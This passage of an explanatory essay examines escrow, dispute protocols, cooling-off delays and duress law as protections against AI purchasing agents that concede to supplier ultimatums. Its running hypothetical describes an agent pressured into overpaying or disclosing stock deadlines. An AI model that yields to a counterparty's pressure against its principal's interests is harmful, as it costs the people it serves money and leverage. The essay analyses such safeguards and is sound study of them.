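American rules on unauthorized payments were written to deal with theft. Regulation E, which covers consumers' debit cards and electronic bank transfers, limits a consumer's loss when someone without actual authority takes money and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If the consumer gives a friend the card and the friend overspends, the friend's payments generally count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank that the friend no longer has permission.

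Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that banks hold users responsible when an authorized shopping agent makes a wrong purchase, and that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against such mistakes.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. But if an agent orders a blue shirt instead of a white one and the shop sends the blue one, the shop has delivered as agreed. Payments made under pressure fit these rules no better than mistakes do, because an agent that gives in to the tenth demand still had authority to pay. Regulation E would not help the manufacturer in any case, because it protects only consumers.

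*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a separate process for disputes between businesses whose agents trade with each other. Stone, who works for SwarmSync.AI, submitted it independently as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The buyer's money stays in escrow after delivery. The buyer normally has 72 hours to object to purchases up to $1,000 and 14 days for larger ones, after which silence counts as approval and the seller gets paid. An agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute.

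In Stone's example, a business owner tells an agent to book a hotel room in "Portland", meaning Portland, Oregon, and the agent books a $250 room in Portland, Maine. The agent flags the booking, the owner files a dispute with a $25 fee, and a panel of AI arbitrators finds the instructions ambiguous. The buyer gets $175 back and the hotel side keeps $75. The buyer also loses half the fee, so the mistake costs the business $87.50 instead of $250. No court could have handled the case so cheaply.

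The silence rule makes the system practical because most deals need no review, but it puts the burden on an owner who may not be paying attention. Someone who goes away for four days could lose the right to dispute a $900 purchase even if their agent flagged it within a minute. The draft also lists nine grounds for a dispute, such as forged records, poor quality and late delivery, but none covers pressure. If the parts arrive on time and work, the manufacturer would have to argue that its agent exceeded its mandate. The proposal is limited to American businesses for now, and Stone leaves consumers' disputes to a later version.

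### The parts order with a way back

Suppose the manufacturer had prepared for a price dispute when it signed the original contract. Under one clause, deliveries must continue while any disputed increase sits in escrow. The owner has also set up the purchasing agent to accept a higher price for only 100 parts at a time. When the supplier demands 140, the agent could proceed in this order:

| Step | How to undo it | Class | What remains |
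|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a second supplier to reserve parts for a week | Release the reservation | R2 | The reservation fee |
| Accept 140 for the next 100 parts, subject to dispute | Cancel any parts not yet delivered | R2 if the contract fixes the cost | A possible cancellation fee |
| Pay 10,000 to the supplier and 4,000 into escrow | Reclaim the 4,000 | R2 if the hold simply expires, R3 if an arbitrator must decide | Escrow or filing fees |
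| Record 140 as a provisional price, hidden from the sales agent | Restore the old price | R1 | Nothing |
| Give up the second supplier's reservation | Ask for the parts again | R4 if somebody else has bought them | The lost alternative |

The agent should leave the last step until the owner has accepted the new price or the dispute is over. If the owner rejects the price first, the agent works back up the table. It restores the record, asks for the 4,000, cancels what it can and buys the reserved parts. The disputed money should be safe even if the supplier goes bankrupt, as long as the escrow account is legally separate from the supplier's property.

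This arrangement also reduces the reward for making the threat. If the ultimatum succeeds, the supplier gets the contract price plus a claim to 4,000 in an account it can't withdraw from. A supplier whose steel costs really have risen can still make its case and collect the money later.

But a supplier with enough power to demand 140 may also demand that the manufacturer give up the escrow clause and pay directly. So either the agent must lack the authority to waive the clause, or the payment system must enforce it. Even then, the supplier can break the contract by stopping deliveries, as it threatened to do before.

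Escrow won't produce parts either. If a manufacturer has no second supplier, cancelling the deal leaves it with the same shortage that made it accept. Loral was in that position. Reversible payment would still have let it accept the gears and dispute the price afterward. A neutral party would have held the price increases, so Loral would not have needed to recover them from Austin.

Nothing in the table can reverse a disclosure, make up lost production time or bring back a lost customer, so these effects need to be prevented in advance. The agent should be most careful about what it discloses when it is trying to gain time.

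### Who pays for cancellations

Sellers bear much of the cost of letting customers undo transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that merchants will find it hard to predict demand if customers undo orders at widely varying rates. A supplier may buy steel for an order that the customer then undoes, and it will probably raise prices for everyone to cover that risk.

An unrestricted right to cancel also lets a buyer profit from changes in the market. Suppose a buyer orders parts at 100 each and can cancel for any reason before delivery, by which time the market price is equally likely to be 90 or 110. The buyer will keep the order if the price is 110, but cancel and reorder at the lower price if it is 90. Compared with a firm contract, the seller loses an average of 5 per part. On an order of 1,000 parts, the right is worth 5,000 to the buyer, so a sensible seller will charge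 for it. Those who would keep commitments firm worry about this, among other things, and it is one reason to limit reversal to particular problems, such as a disputed price increase.

Escrow can cost a supplier little. A supplier that borrows at 10 percent a year and waits 21 days for a disputed 40,000 pays about 230 in interest. The delay is harder on a small firm that can't borrow, especially if buyers hold back the entire price instead of only the disputed part.

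Somebody also has to fund refunds when a seller has already spent the money. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design, the operator may have to pay, so it is in effect lending to every seller whose sales can still be refunded. It can limit this exposure by keeping part of each seller's revenue in reserve, paying sellers later, or capping how much they sell on refundable terms. The first two options pass some of the cost back to sellers, including honest ones.

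Easy reversal can make users and developers careless. If somebody else pays for an agent's mistakes, its user has less reason to set limits, and its developer has less reason to fix it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests treating reversals like insurance, with premiums, deductibles or co-payments. A user who always pays the first $20 of a mistaken purchase would still have some reason to watch the agent.

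Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. An agent can reserve rooms at ten hotels, keep searching for a better price and cancel at least nine of them, without any effort from its user. A dishonest customer can keep the goods and claim that the agent misunderstood, and the shop can't check this without seeing the customer's instructions. A buyer can also pressure a seller by threatening to open a dispute, which would freeze the seller's money for three weeks, unless the seller takes 20 percent off the price. A seller with wages to pay on Friday might agree.

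Stone's filing fee is meant to discourage this. The fee is 10 percent of the transaction, within limits, and the buyer gets it back after winning but forfeits it after a frivolous claim. For the $250 hotel room, a dishonest buyer risks $25 to gain $250, so the claim is profitable on average if the chance of a full refund is above about 9 percent. The fee deters less on large deals because it stops rising at $1,000. On a $40,000 payment, the claim is profitable if that chance is above about 2.4 percent.

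Stone would also limit each principal's disputes to 0.5 percent of its transactions over the past 30 days. The manufacturer, which makes 10,000 purchases a year, could file about four disputes a month. If the operator applied the limit strictly, a firm that makes fewer than 200 purchases a month could not file any, although a small firm may be the least able to absorb the loss from a bad deal.

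## The case for a mandatory delay before a commitment binds

Escrow protects the manufacturer's money after its agent has agreed to a deal, while a mandatory delay takes effect earlier, before the deal binds. The agent can accept an offer at any moment, but the acceptance has no effect until a fixed time has passed. In the parts order, the supplier's ten-minute deadline would pass while the agent's acceptance of 140 was still pending, and the owner could withdraw the acceptance after the meeting.

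Supporters of delay point out that pressure often depends on rushing the victim. A false deadline or an invented rise in steel prices works best on a victim who commits before checking the claim. A waiting period is also easy to enforce, because a program can count 24 hours without judging whether a message was a threat.

Lawmakers have tried three kinds of delay for people. The first comes before agreement, while the offer stays open. The second comes between agreement and performance, before the money moves. The third lets the deal go through at once but gives one side some time to withdraw.

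### Severance agreements in the United States

American employers often offer departing workers extra money to give up their legal claims. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 regulates waivers of age discrimination claims. Under the Act's terms in the U.S. Code (2023), the worker must have at least 21 days to consider the agreement, or 45 if the employer makes the offer to a group. After signing, the worker has at least seven days to revoke, and the agreement has no effect until those days are over. EEOC's *ADEA* (2007), an informal letter from the agency that enforces the Act, confirms that the 21 days and the seven days must run one after the other, so a worker who uses both periods in full has four weeks.

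The employer must also advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer and pay something beyond what it already owes. In a dispute, whoever relies on the waiver has to prove that it met these conditions, whereas someone claiming duress has to prove the threat and the lack of alternatives.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a worker may sign before the 21-day consideration period ends, but the employer may not pressure workers to do so by threatening to withdraw or change the offer, or by giving better terms to those who sign early. Nobody can shorten the seven-day revocation period that follows signing, even by agreement.

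In Oubre v. Entergy Operations (1998), the US Supreme Court considered a worker who had only 14 days to decide whether to waive her claims in exchange for severance, and no time to revoke the waiver. She kept the money and sued anyway, and the court held that the waiver did not bar her suit. Had she relied on duress, keeping the money for months might well have looked like affirming the waiver.

### Suspicious payments in the United Kingdom

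A fraudster who poses as a builder or a bank official can persuade a customer to send money voluntarily. Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* that a British bank could warn the customer but ultimately had to carry out a valid instruction. The money normally had to arrive by the end of the next business day, according to the RPC, a committee that reviews the government's impact assessments.

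Since October 30, 2024, a bank has been able to hold a sterling payment within the UK for longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the payment resulted from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lists further conditions. The bank must find those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, must need more time to question the customer or a third party, and may not hold the payment longer than necessary. It must also tell the customer about the hold and cover any resulting charges or interest.

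The hold can last until the end of the fourth business day, but banks must not routinely use all of it. Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* notes that a bank must pay as soon as its inquiries show that it should. The FCA, the financial regulator, describes the aim in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) as preventing more fraud with as little effect as possible on legitimate payments.

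Most payments therefore go through at their usual speed, which makes this much less disruptive than a universal wait. It would probably not help the manufacturer, though. The supplier's ultimatum is a threat, but not obviously fraud, and an invoice from a regular supplier is unlikely to make a bank suspicious.

### The right to withdraw in Europe

Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery. Exceptions include perishable goods, custom-made goods and certain hotel bookings, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site.

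This right of withdrawal was often tedious to use, so lawmakers added Article 11a to the Consumer Rights Directive. It requires traders to provide a withdrawal function for contracts that consumers make through an online interface (EU Monitor). The duty took effect on June 19, 2026, and the function must be prominent and easy to find (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). The consumer first asks to withdraw and then confirms the request (Heywood, *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026*). Shoppers can expect to find the function on the website or app where they made the purchase (ECC-Net, *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases*, 2026).

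An agent that can press a "buy" button can presumably also press a button to withdraw from the purchase. A household could have a second program review purchases from the past two weeks and withdraw from the bad ones. The manufacturer could not do this, because only consumers have the right to withdraw.

American federal law offers much less. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers until midnight of the third business day to cancel many sales of $25 or more made at their homes. It does not cover agents' online purchases, because it excludes sales made entirely online.

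| When the wait comes | Legal model | Length | If the protected person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agreement | US severance waivers | 21 days, or 45 for a group | There is no deal |
| After signing, before the agreement takes effect | US severance waivers | 7 days | The deal takes effect |
| Before performance | UK payment holds | Up to the end of the fourth business day | The bank decides whether to pay |
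| After the deal is complete | EU online purchases | 14 days | The deal stands |

The last column is very important for agents because their owners may not notice a deal in time. If silence means refusal, an owner who is away for a month loses some good deals but avoids the bad ones.

### When a right to withdraw is worth its cost

American shops often accept returns although no statute requires it. In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011) modelled the buyer's right to withdraw as a trade-off. The buyer learns about the goods by having them, but the goods lose value in the meantime, and the seller needs protection against that loss.

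Suppose a shopper finds that a new coat doesn't fit and is worth only 20 to her. If the shop can still sell it for 85, returning it makes sense. If the coat has gone out of fashion and would sell for only 10, she might as well keep it. Withdrawal is therefore most useful when buyers learn a lot quickly and the goods hold their value.

Ben-Shahar and Posner concluded that the right to withdraw has a plausible economic basis, at least as a default rule that the parties can agree to change. They saw an early form of it in ProCD v. Zeidenberg, an American case about software whose license terms the buyer could read only after paying. The court enforced the license, partly because the buyer could have returned the software after reading the terms.

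An owner reviewing an agent's deal mostly needs to learn about the deal rather than the goods. The owner may not know that the agent has agreed to anything, what the counterparty said, or what other sellers charge, but can find out within hours, usually before the supplier has shipped or even made the goods. Custom-made parts lose most of their resale value once the supplier cuts the steel, but waiting a day before cutting may cost the supplier almost nothing.

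In *Why Withdrawal Rights?*, Eidenmüller thought Ben-Shahar and Posner's model too narrow because it covers only buyers who are unsure what the goods are worth. He separately justified withdrawal rights as a response to pressure. A door-to-door salesman can use surprise, time pressure and the difficulty of ending the conversation to distort what a buyer wants. A right to withdraw makes sense if the distortion normally fades within the cooling-off period. The right must be mandatory, because a buyer under pressure would sign away an optional one.

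Eidenmüller would have let online shoppers choose between a contract with a right to withdraw and a slightly cheaper one without it, rather than making the right mandatory. He reasoned that somebody at a computer at home can resist sales tactics more easily than somebody in a shop. That assumption fails if the online buyer is an agent that gives in to insistence. A seller who can talk such an agent into a bad price can also talk it into the contract without the right, so Eidenmüller's argument about doorstep sales seems to fit this kind of buyer better.

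Withdrawal rights also affect how sellers behave before a sale. In *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) studied sellers who advise buyers on whether a product suits them. They found that generous cancellation terms make this advice more credible, presumably because a seller who has to take the goods back gains less by exaggerating. A legal minimum can leave buyers better off even if it is below what sellers already offer. Similarly, a supplier has less reason to bully an agent into accepting if the supplier gains nothing from the acceptance until the next day.

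The main worry is that buyers would overuse the right to withdraw. *Fairness Crowded Out by Law* (Borges and Irlenbusch, 2007) describes how returns in Germany rose drastically after withdrawal became a legal right, although most sellers had already accepted returns. In the paper's experiment, buyers seemed to treat the right as a friendly gesture when sellers offered it voluntarily, and avoided exploiting it too much. They were less restrained when the law provided the right, and small return costs made little difference. Eidenmüller cites the same article's figure that 10 percent of customers account for 40 percent of withdrawals. An agent told to minimize costs would not show restraint even when sellers offered the right voluntarily, so sellers could face many more buyers who behave like that 10 percent.

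### Delays in software

The simplest software delay is a queue. The agent instructs the bank or the company's payment program to pay an invoice, and the bank or program holds the instruction for a set time before carrying it out. The owner can delete it during that time. Email programs with an "undo send" button work the same way, usually for a few seconds.

A queue can also hold outgoing messages, which makes it one of the few protections against disclosure. If the agent writes that the production line stops on Thursday, a filter or a person can remove the sentence before the supplier sees it. Delaying every message by a day would make bargaining impractical, so a firm could reasonably delay only those that mention stock, deadlines or price limits.

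Blockchains, shared ledgers in which completed payments are usually final, have a stricter version called a timelock. On Bitcoin, a signed transaction can carry an earliest date, and the network will not accept it before then. On Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs, a timelock is often a program that controls an account:

1. Somebody with permission to propose a payment submits it to the timelock.
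2. The timelock records it publicly and starts a countdown, for example of two days.
3. Anybody with permission to cancel can remove the payment during the countdown.
4. When the countdown ends, the timelock lets the payment go through.

In a common design, any change to the length of the delay must itself wait out the current delay, so a counterparty gains nothing by persuading an agent to shorten it. The owner, not the agent, should hold the power to cancel a pending commitment, because a counterparty could talk the agent out of using it.

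An agent can also accept subject to confirmation, for instance by replying that 140 is acceptable if the manufacturer confirms by noon tomorrow. The reviewer could be the owner, another program that compares prices, or both. In common-law countries such a reply usually binds neither side, so the supplier may sell the parts to someone else that afternoon. The agent can reduce this risk by asking for a firm offer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant that promises in a signed document to keep an offer open must do so for the stated time, up to three months, even if the buyer pays nothing.

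### The value of waiting

A short calculation shows when a delay is worth having. Suppose an agent receives an offer that looks good. With probability *q* the offer is exploitative and accepting it loses *L*. Otherwise it is genuine and accepting it gains *G*. Accepting immediately therefore has an expected value of:

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

Waiting gives somebody time to review the offer. Let *d* be the chance that the review catches an exploitative offer, and *f* the chance that it wrongly rejects a genuine one. The expected gain from genuine offers falls to (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*G*, and the expected loss from exploitative ones falls to *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. The offer may also lapse during the wait, with probability *x*, in which case the agent gains and loses nothing from it. Finally, the wait itself costs *c*, whatever happens. The expected value of waiting is:

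(1 − *x*)[(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*G* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L*] − *c*

Suppose a genuine offer gains the agent 100 and an exploitative one loses it 1,000. A review during the delay rejects 80 percent of exploitative offers and 5 percent of genuine ones, 10 percent of offers lapse, and waiting reduces the payoff by 2. If *q* is the probability that an offer is exploitative, the expected value of accepting now is 100 − 1,100*q*, and the expected value of waiting is 83.5 − 265.5*q*. The two are equal when *q* is just under 2 percent, and waiting is better when *q* is higher.

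| Chance that the offer is exploitative | Accept now | Wait, review catches 80% | Wait, review catches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 81 | 74 |
| 5% | 45 | 70 | 34 |
| 10% | −10 | 57 | −15 |
| 40% | −340 | −23 | −311 |

The agent can always refuse, which is worth zero here. With these numbers, it should accept immediately when the rate of exploitation is below 2 percent, wait when it is between 2 and about 31 percent, and refuse when it is higher.

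The last column shows that a delay helps only if the review works. If *d* is zero, waiting is never the best choice. When accepting now has a positive value, waiting yields at most 90 percent of that value, minus 2. When accepting now has a negative value, waiting does too, so the agent should refuse. At 40 percent, waiting scores slightly higher than accepting only because a tenth of the bad offers lapse.

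When 5 percent of offers are exploitative, the review only has to catch about 24 percent of them for waiting to be better than accepting immediately. An agent reviewing its own decision may not catch that many, because software does not calm down during a delay as a person might.

A delay failed to protect Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, because nobody caught the problem in time. In April 2022 an attacker proposed a change that would hand over the project's funds. The rules required a one-day wait before an emergency vote could pass it. The proposal was public during the wait, but nobody stopped it. The attacker then borrowed enough voting power to approve it, and the project lost about $180 million.

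### Exploding offers

The counterparty largely controls *x*, which the formula treats as a matter of luck. If the agent needs 24 hours and the supplier sets a ten-minute deadline, *x* rises to 1 and waiting is worth −2. At *q* = 5 percent, an agent that believes the deadline should then accept immediately for an expected 45. An exploitative counterparty wants this, because the review would have caught it four times out of five, so it will set a short deadline even if it would be willing to wait a week.

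If an agent has a fixed rule of refusing any offer that would expire during the delay, and tells counterparties so in advance, a supplier gains nothing by insisting on a false deadline. The supplier would do better to drop the deadline and hope the offer passes the review.

A mandatory delay makes the agent miss good offers whose deadlines are real. Suppose the agent receives 100 offers. Five are exploitative and lose 1,000 each, while the other 95 are genuine and worth 100 each, but ten of those expire within the hour. Accepting all 100 at once yields 95 × 100 − 5 × 1,000, or 4,500. Under the rule, the agent loses the ten urgent bargains, worth 1,000. The review wrongly rejects 5 percent of the other 85 genuine offers, so they bring in 8,075. The exploitative sellers drop their deadlines, and one of the five gets through, at a loss of 1,000. After waiting costs of 2 per offer, the total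 is 6,875. The rule would still do better than accepting everything unless 35 or more of the 95 genuine offers had real short deadlines.

A mandatory delay works only if the agent never makes exceptions. If it accepts offers that seem too good to miss, exploiters will make their offers look that good. The agent should also announce the rule, because otherwise it loses urgent bargains without discouraging false deadlines. Publishing the rule helps the agent in much the same way that visibly lacking the power to concede helps Schelling's negotiator.

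Buyers who delay miss fewer real bargains if many others follow the same rule. Participating American universities have a similar agreement, a Council of Graduate Schools resolution not to make students answer offers of financial support before April 15. A university that waits loses little because its rivals are waiting too. If most purchasing agents took a day to accept, sellers with perishable stock would learn to advertise it a day earlier.

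Counterparties will look for ways around the rule. A supplier can offer 140 today and 150 tomorrow, which leaves the offer open but penalizes the wait. American severance law treats this as pressure and bars employers from giving better terms to those who sign early. The agent could refuse any discount that expires during the delay. A supplier that knows the delay is 24 hours can also send its offer on a Friday evening, so the delay should count only hours when someone is available to review the offer.

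### Emergencies, moving markets and routine purchases

The formula gives a lapsed offer a value of zero. That is reasonable for a bargain the buyer can do without, but not for the parts order, where a supplier that won't wait could shut down the factory. If waiting a day has a 10 percent chance of causing the 100,000 stoppage, it costs 10,000 on average. The overpayment it might avoid is 40,000, so, leaving aside anything a court might later award, waiting makes sense only if it gives the owner more than a 25 percent chance of avoiding the increase. If the chance of a stoppage is 40 percent, waiting can't be worthwhile, because its average cost equals the whole overpayment.

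The length of the delay should depend on how long the factory's stock will last. If the line will stop on Thursday, the manufacturer can wait a day after an ultimatum that arrives on Monday, but not after one that arrives on Wednesday evening.

Cooling-off laws already make exceptions for emergencies. The Federal Trade Commission lets a buyer who called the seller in a genuine personal emergency waive the three-day right to cancel by signing a handwritten statement that describes the problem. European consumers have no right to withdraw from urgent repairs that they asked a trader to come and make. An agent's delay needs a similar exception, but an exception gives counterparties a reason to invent emergencies. The agent should therefore use it only when the principal's own records show the emergency, such as a stock count showing two days of parts left, and not because a supplier says time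 is short.

Delays also work badly where prices move quickly, because a buyer who can still back out can profit from a change in the market, as with an unrestricted right to cancel. The European right to cancel excludes goods whose price depends on fluctuations in financial markets for much the same reason. The parties can sometimes avoid the problem by agreeing on a formula, such as the published price of steel plus 30, that sets the price on the day the deal takes effect. The owner still gets a day to review the deal, and the seller doesn't have to guess tomorrow's price.

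Most purchases carry so little risk that delaying all of them would waste money. In the earlier example, if only one offer in 1,000 is exploitative, accepting immediately is worth about 99 and waiting is worth about 83. Over 10,000 purchases a year, a firm that delayed every one would lose roughly 157,000. As with approvals, it could reserve the delay for deals that are unusual or hard to reverse.

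Delays also add up when one deal depends on another. Suppose a carmaker's agent orders brakes, the brake maker's agent orders castings, and the foundry's agent orders iron. If each firm waits 24 hours and orders its materials only once its customer is bound, a chain of five firms needs five days for orders that their agents could have placed within a minute. The firms could all wait at the same time and finish in one day, but each would then be planning around an order that its customer might still withdraw.

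## The case for keeping commitments firm

Delays, escrow and cancellation rights make a deal less certain for the other side. More fundamentally, defenders of firm commitments also argue that people under pressure sometimes need to be able to bind themselves, and that a rule letting them out of their promises can leave them worse off.

Schelling (1980) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that she will inform on him. She would gladly promise to keep quiet, and both of them want that promise to hold, but nothing will stop her from going to the police once she is free. Schelling suggests that she could give him material for blackmail, either by confessing to a past act or by committing one in front of him. A law that voided all such promises to protect victims would not help her.

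Businesses also need the power to make binding promises. Schelling points out that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, since its promise to repay would be worth little.

If every kidnapping victim could bind herself to silence, kidnapping would be safer for the kidnapper and probably more common. Schelling noted that being unable to make a credible promise can protect people. In a secret ballot, a voter can't prove how she voted, so nobody gains by threatening her. Firm promises can help a victim once a threat exists, but they can also encourage people to make threats, and much of the dispute is about which effect is larger.

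### When the supplier means it

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, argue that courts should uphold any deal made under a credible threat not to deal. Suppose a supplier is losing money at the old price and will stop delivering unless the price goes up. The buyer would rather pay than lose the goods. If the supplier knows a court will later return the increase to the buyer, it has no reason to accept the increase. It stops delivering, and the buyer loses the option she would have chosen.

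In a 2003 draft of the article, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar state exactly when a supplier's threat to break the contract is credible. Let *p* be the contract price, *C* the supplier's new cost, and *D* what the supplier expects to pay if it breaks the contract. The threat is credible if *C* − *p* is greater than *D*. The buyer's desperation is not part of this condition, because harm to the buyer does not by itself make walking away profitable for the supplier.

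*D* is often much smaller than the buyer's real loss. Judgments come late, buyers settle for less to avoid a trial, and courts leave out losses that are hard to prove. The supplier may also run out of money. In an example from Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, the correct award is 1,000, but the court is equally likely to award 500 or 1,500. A supplier with only 1,100 pays either 500 or 1,100, an average of 800.

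Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's main example is Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco, an American case from 1990. Galtaco had a three-year contract to supply castings for brakes. After two years, with losses mounting, Galtaco said it would shut down unless Kelsey-Hayes paid 30 percent more, and a month later it demanded another 30 percent. Kelsey-Hayes agreed both times but later refused to pay anything above the original price. The court found duress. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think the threat was real, because Galtaco's board had already decided to close the business, which did close when the contract ended. If Galtaco had foreseen the ruling, it would have closed sooner, and Kelsey-Hayes would have had no castings.

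Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, disagrees with them about the remedy but makes a similar complaint about this case. The court wanted to avoid a stoppage that would probably have halted one of Ford's vehicle lines, but it did not mention that its ruling might cause the next supplier in Galtaco's position to stop supplying.

### Bluffers and suppliers in trouble

Suppose each part is worth 200 to the manufacturer and the contract price is 100. Some of the suppliers that demand 140 are in real trouble because their cost has risen to 130. They have no money to pay damages and will walk away if the manufacturer refuses. Others are bluffing, since their cost is 80 and they would still deliver at 100. The manufacturer can't tell the two groups apart.

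If courts enforce the new price and the purchasing agent always agrees to it, the manufacturer gains 60 on every part. If courts always cancel the increase and suppliers foresee this, a bluffer has no reason to ask for it and delivers at 100, so the manufacturer gains 100, but a supplier in trouble leaves and the manufacturer gains nothing. If a share *r* of suppliers is in trouble, the average gain is 100 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 60 only if *r* is below 40 percent.

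This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent always pays. Even if courts enforce agreed price increases, a buyer can refuse to agree to one. A manufacturer that expects fewer than 40 percent of suppliers to be in trouble can refuse every supplier and gain 100 × (1 − *r*) whatever the courts do. In this example, the right to cancel helps only a buyer who pays when it should have refused. An agent that gives in to insistence needs that help, though a disciplined purchasing manager may not.

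Whether cancellation is better also depends on the price. A supplier in trouble would deliver for anything above 130. If the manufacturer could bargain the price down to about 130, it would gain 70, and cancellation would be better only when *r* was below 30 percent. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suggest that a buyer who sees a supplier's costs jump should announce that she will pay just enough for the supplier to break even. The supplier could then make no credible threat to get more, provided that a court would enforce her offer.

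If the manufacturer could also collect damages of 25 per part from a supplier that left, the threshold would rise from 40 to about 53 percent. If leaving cost the supplier more than 30 per part, it would rather deliver at 100, so its threat to leave would not be credible. The manufacturer could arrange this by having the supplier deposit 31 per part with a neutral party, which the supplier would forfeit if it stopped delivering. The deposit makes the original promise firmer, so there is less need to argue about the second one. But if costs have a 10 percent chance of jumping to 130, a supplier bound by the deposit expects to lose 3 per part and will probably add that to its price.

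The example also assumes that suppliers know what courts will do. A struggling supplier that didn't know would deliver at 140 and then have to return 40. Kelsey-Hayes benefited from such a surprise, but buyers can't count on it once suppliers have read the case.

Finally, a court may be able to check whether the supplier's costs really rose. The table gives the manufacturer's average gain per part, assuming its agent always pays 140 when a supplier demands it.

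| Suppliers in real trouble | Courts always enforce 140 | Courts never enforce it | Courts enforce it only if costs really rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 96 |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | 84 |
| 70% | 60 | 30 | 72 |

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar prefer the rule in the last column when buyers can't see a supplier's costs, so they defend only some of the deals that threats produce. The rule also works when courts make some mistakes. If courts overlook a genuine cost increase one time in five, the supplier needs a price rise 25 percent larger to make up for the risk. The smallest increase it will accept goes from 30 to 37.50, so it still delivers at a price of 140. The rule works less well when courts also believe bluffers, because bluffing then becomes profitable.

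### Threats made for profit

A supplier can deliberately make its threat to leave credible. Suppose a supplier that was bluffing lets a cheap steel contract lapse, which raises its cost per part from 80 to 105. It would now lose 5 per part at the old price of 100, so the threat is credible. If the manufacturer then pays 140, the supplier earns 35 per part instead of 20. The manufacturer pays 40 more per part, but the supplier gains only 15 because the other 25 is wasted on its higher costs.

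Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that this is a problem and think courts should refuse to enforce a deal if they can detect the manipulation. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, reach a similar rule, under which a victim should be able to cancel a deal if the other side invested solely to transfer wealth to itself.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, gives the fullest reply. He asks what the supplier would have done if it had been unable to make a threat. A supplier in trouble would have stopped delivering anyway, so its message is a warning, and both sides gain from being able to agree on a new price. If the supplier would have kept delivering, Elhauge calls its threat contrived and would cancel the resulting deal, even if the supplier would have carried out the threat once it had made it.

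A contrived threat can become credible in several ways. A supplier can withhold deliveries one day at a time, losing little each day while the buyer's losses mount. A supplier with many customers may also want a reputation for carrying out threats. Suppose a supplier whose parts cost it 80 each stops delivering to the manufacturer and loses its profit of 20 per part. If this frightens another customer of the same size into paying 140, the supplier gains an extra 40 per part there. Its threat against the manufacturer is credible, but only because courts will enforce the other customer's deal; otherwise, stopping would only lose it money. As Elhauge points out, a judge who looks only at credibility therefore has no basis for choosing a rule, because the threat's credibility depends on whether courts enforce such deals.

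Repeated dealings can also restrain a supplier. The manufacturer can take its business elsewhere after one ultimatum, and Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each side values future deals more than the gain from cheating now. But this restraint is weak when the supplier is near bankruptcy or when a purchasing agent picks a new seller for every order.

Elhauge's test also limits how much a supplier in trouble can demand. If 130 would keep it delivering, a threat to stop unless it gets 140 is partly contrived. He cites an illustration from the Restatement in which the price of metal rises and a supplier demands 75 cents for castings it had promised at 50. Rivals charge 55 cents but can't deliver for several months. The rise in metal prices could justify 55 cents, but the supplier can get 75 only because the buyer needs the castings sooner.

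This seems a better test than credibility alone because it accounts for how a ruling affects the next supplier's decision to threaten. But it is harder to apply, because a court has to work out what would have happened without the threat.

### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when somebody agrees to very bad terms because of a pressing need. Shavell lists several ways it wastes money. Some people spend effort creating the need. Others overspend on precautions, such as a spare engine for a ship that a tug could easily rescue. Firms also invest less if a partner can later demand the proceeds. But high prices encourage rescuers to look for ships in distress.

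Shavell would distinguish between a need that the threatening party created and one that arose by itself. He imagines a builder who uses a needlessly expensive method that other builders don't know, then threatens to quit halfway unless the customer pays more. A court should cancel the increase whatever its size, because builders would then have no reason to choose the method. The need arises by itself when a restaurant loses power on New Year's Eve and the only electrician in town charges $2,000 for a job that normally costs $80. The repair is still worth having, so a court should let the deal stand at a reasonable price, which Shavell guesses would be at most several hundred dollars.

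Courts sometimes uphold large price increases when the seller's difficulty is genuine. In Goebel v. Linn, a Michigan case from 1882, a mild winter ruined the ice crop, and brewers agreed to pay $3.50 for ice instead of $2.00. No other supplier had ice. The court enforced the new price.

Shavell responds that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's conclusion is right if a court must either enforce the whole increase or cancel it, but that a court able to reduce the price has a better option. In the parts example, a supplier in trouble would still deliver under a ceiling of 132, and the manufacturer would be left with 68 per part instead of 60. But if the court underestimated the supplier's cost and set the ceiling at 125, the supplier would stop delivering and the manufacturer would be left with nothing. Shavell therefore recommends generous ceilings and few interventions.

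In *Duress as Rent-Seeking*, Seidenfeld and Mungan argue that Shavell's approach would condemn too many threats, because a threat is not always wrongful even if the party making it created the victim's predicament.

### Agents that can bind themselves

AI agents will often need to make promises that the other side can rely on. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a hypothetical trade between two assistants whose users have competing preferences. One assistant gives up some of its user's preferences, and the other compensates it in a virtual currency. If the first could withdraw its concession after being paid, or the second could take back its payment, neither would have much reason to trade.

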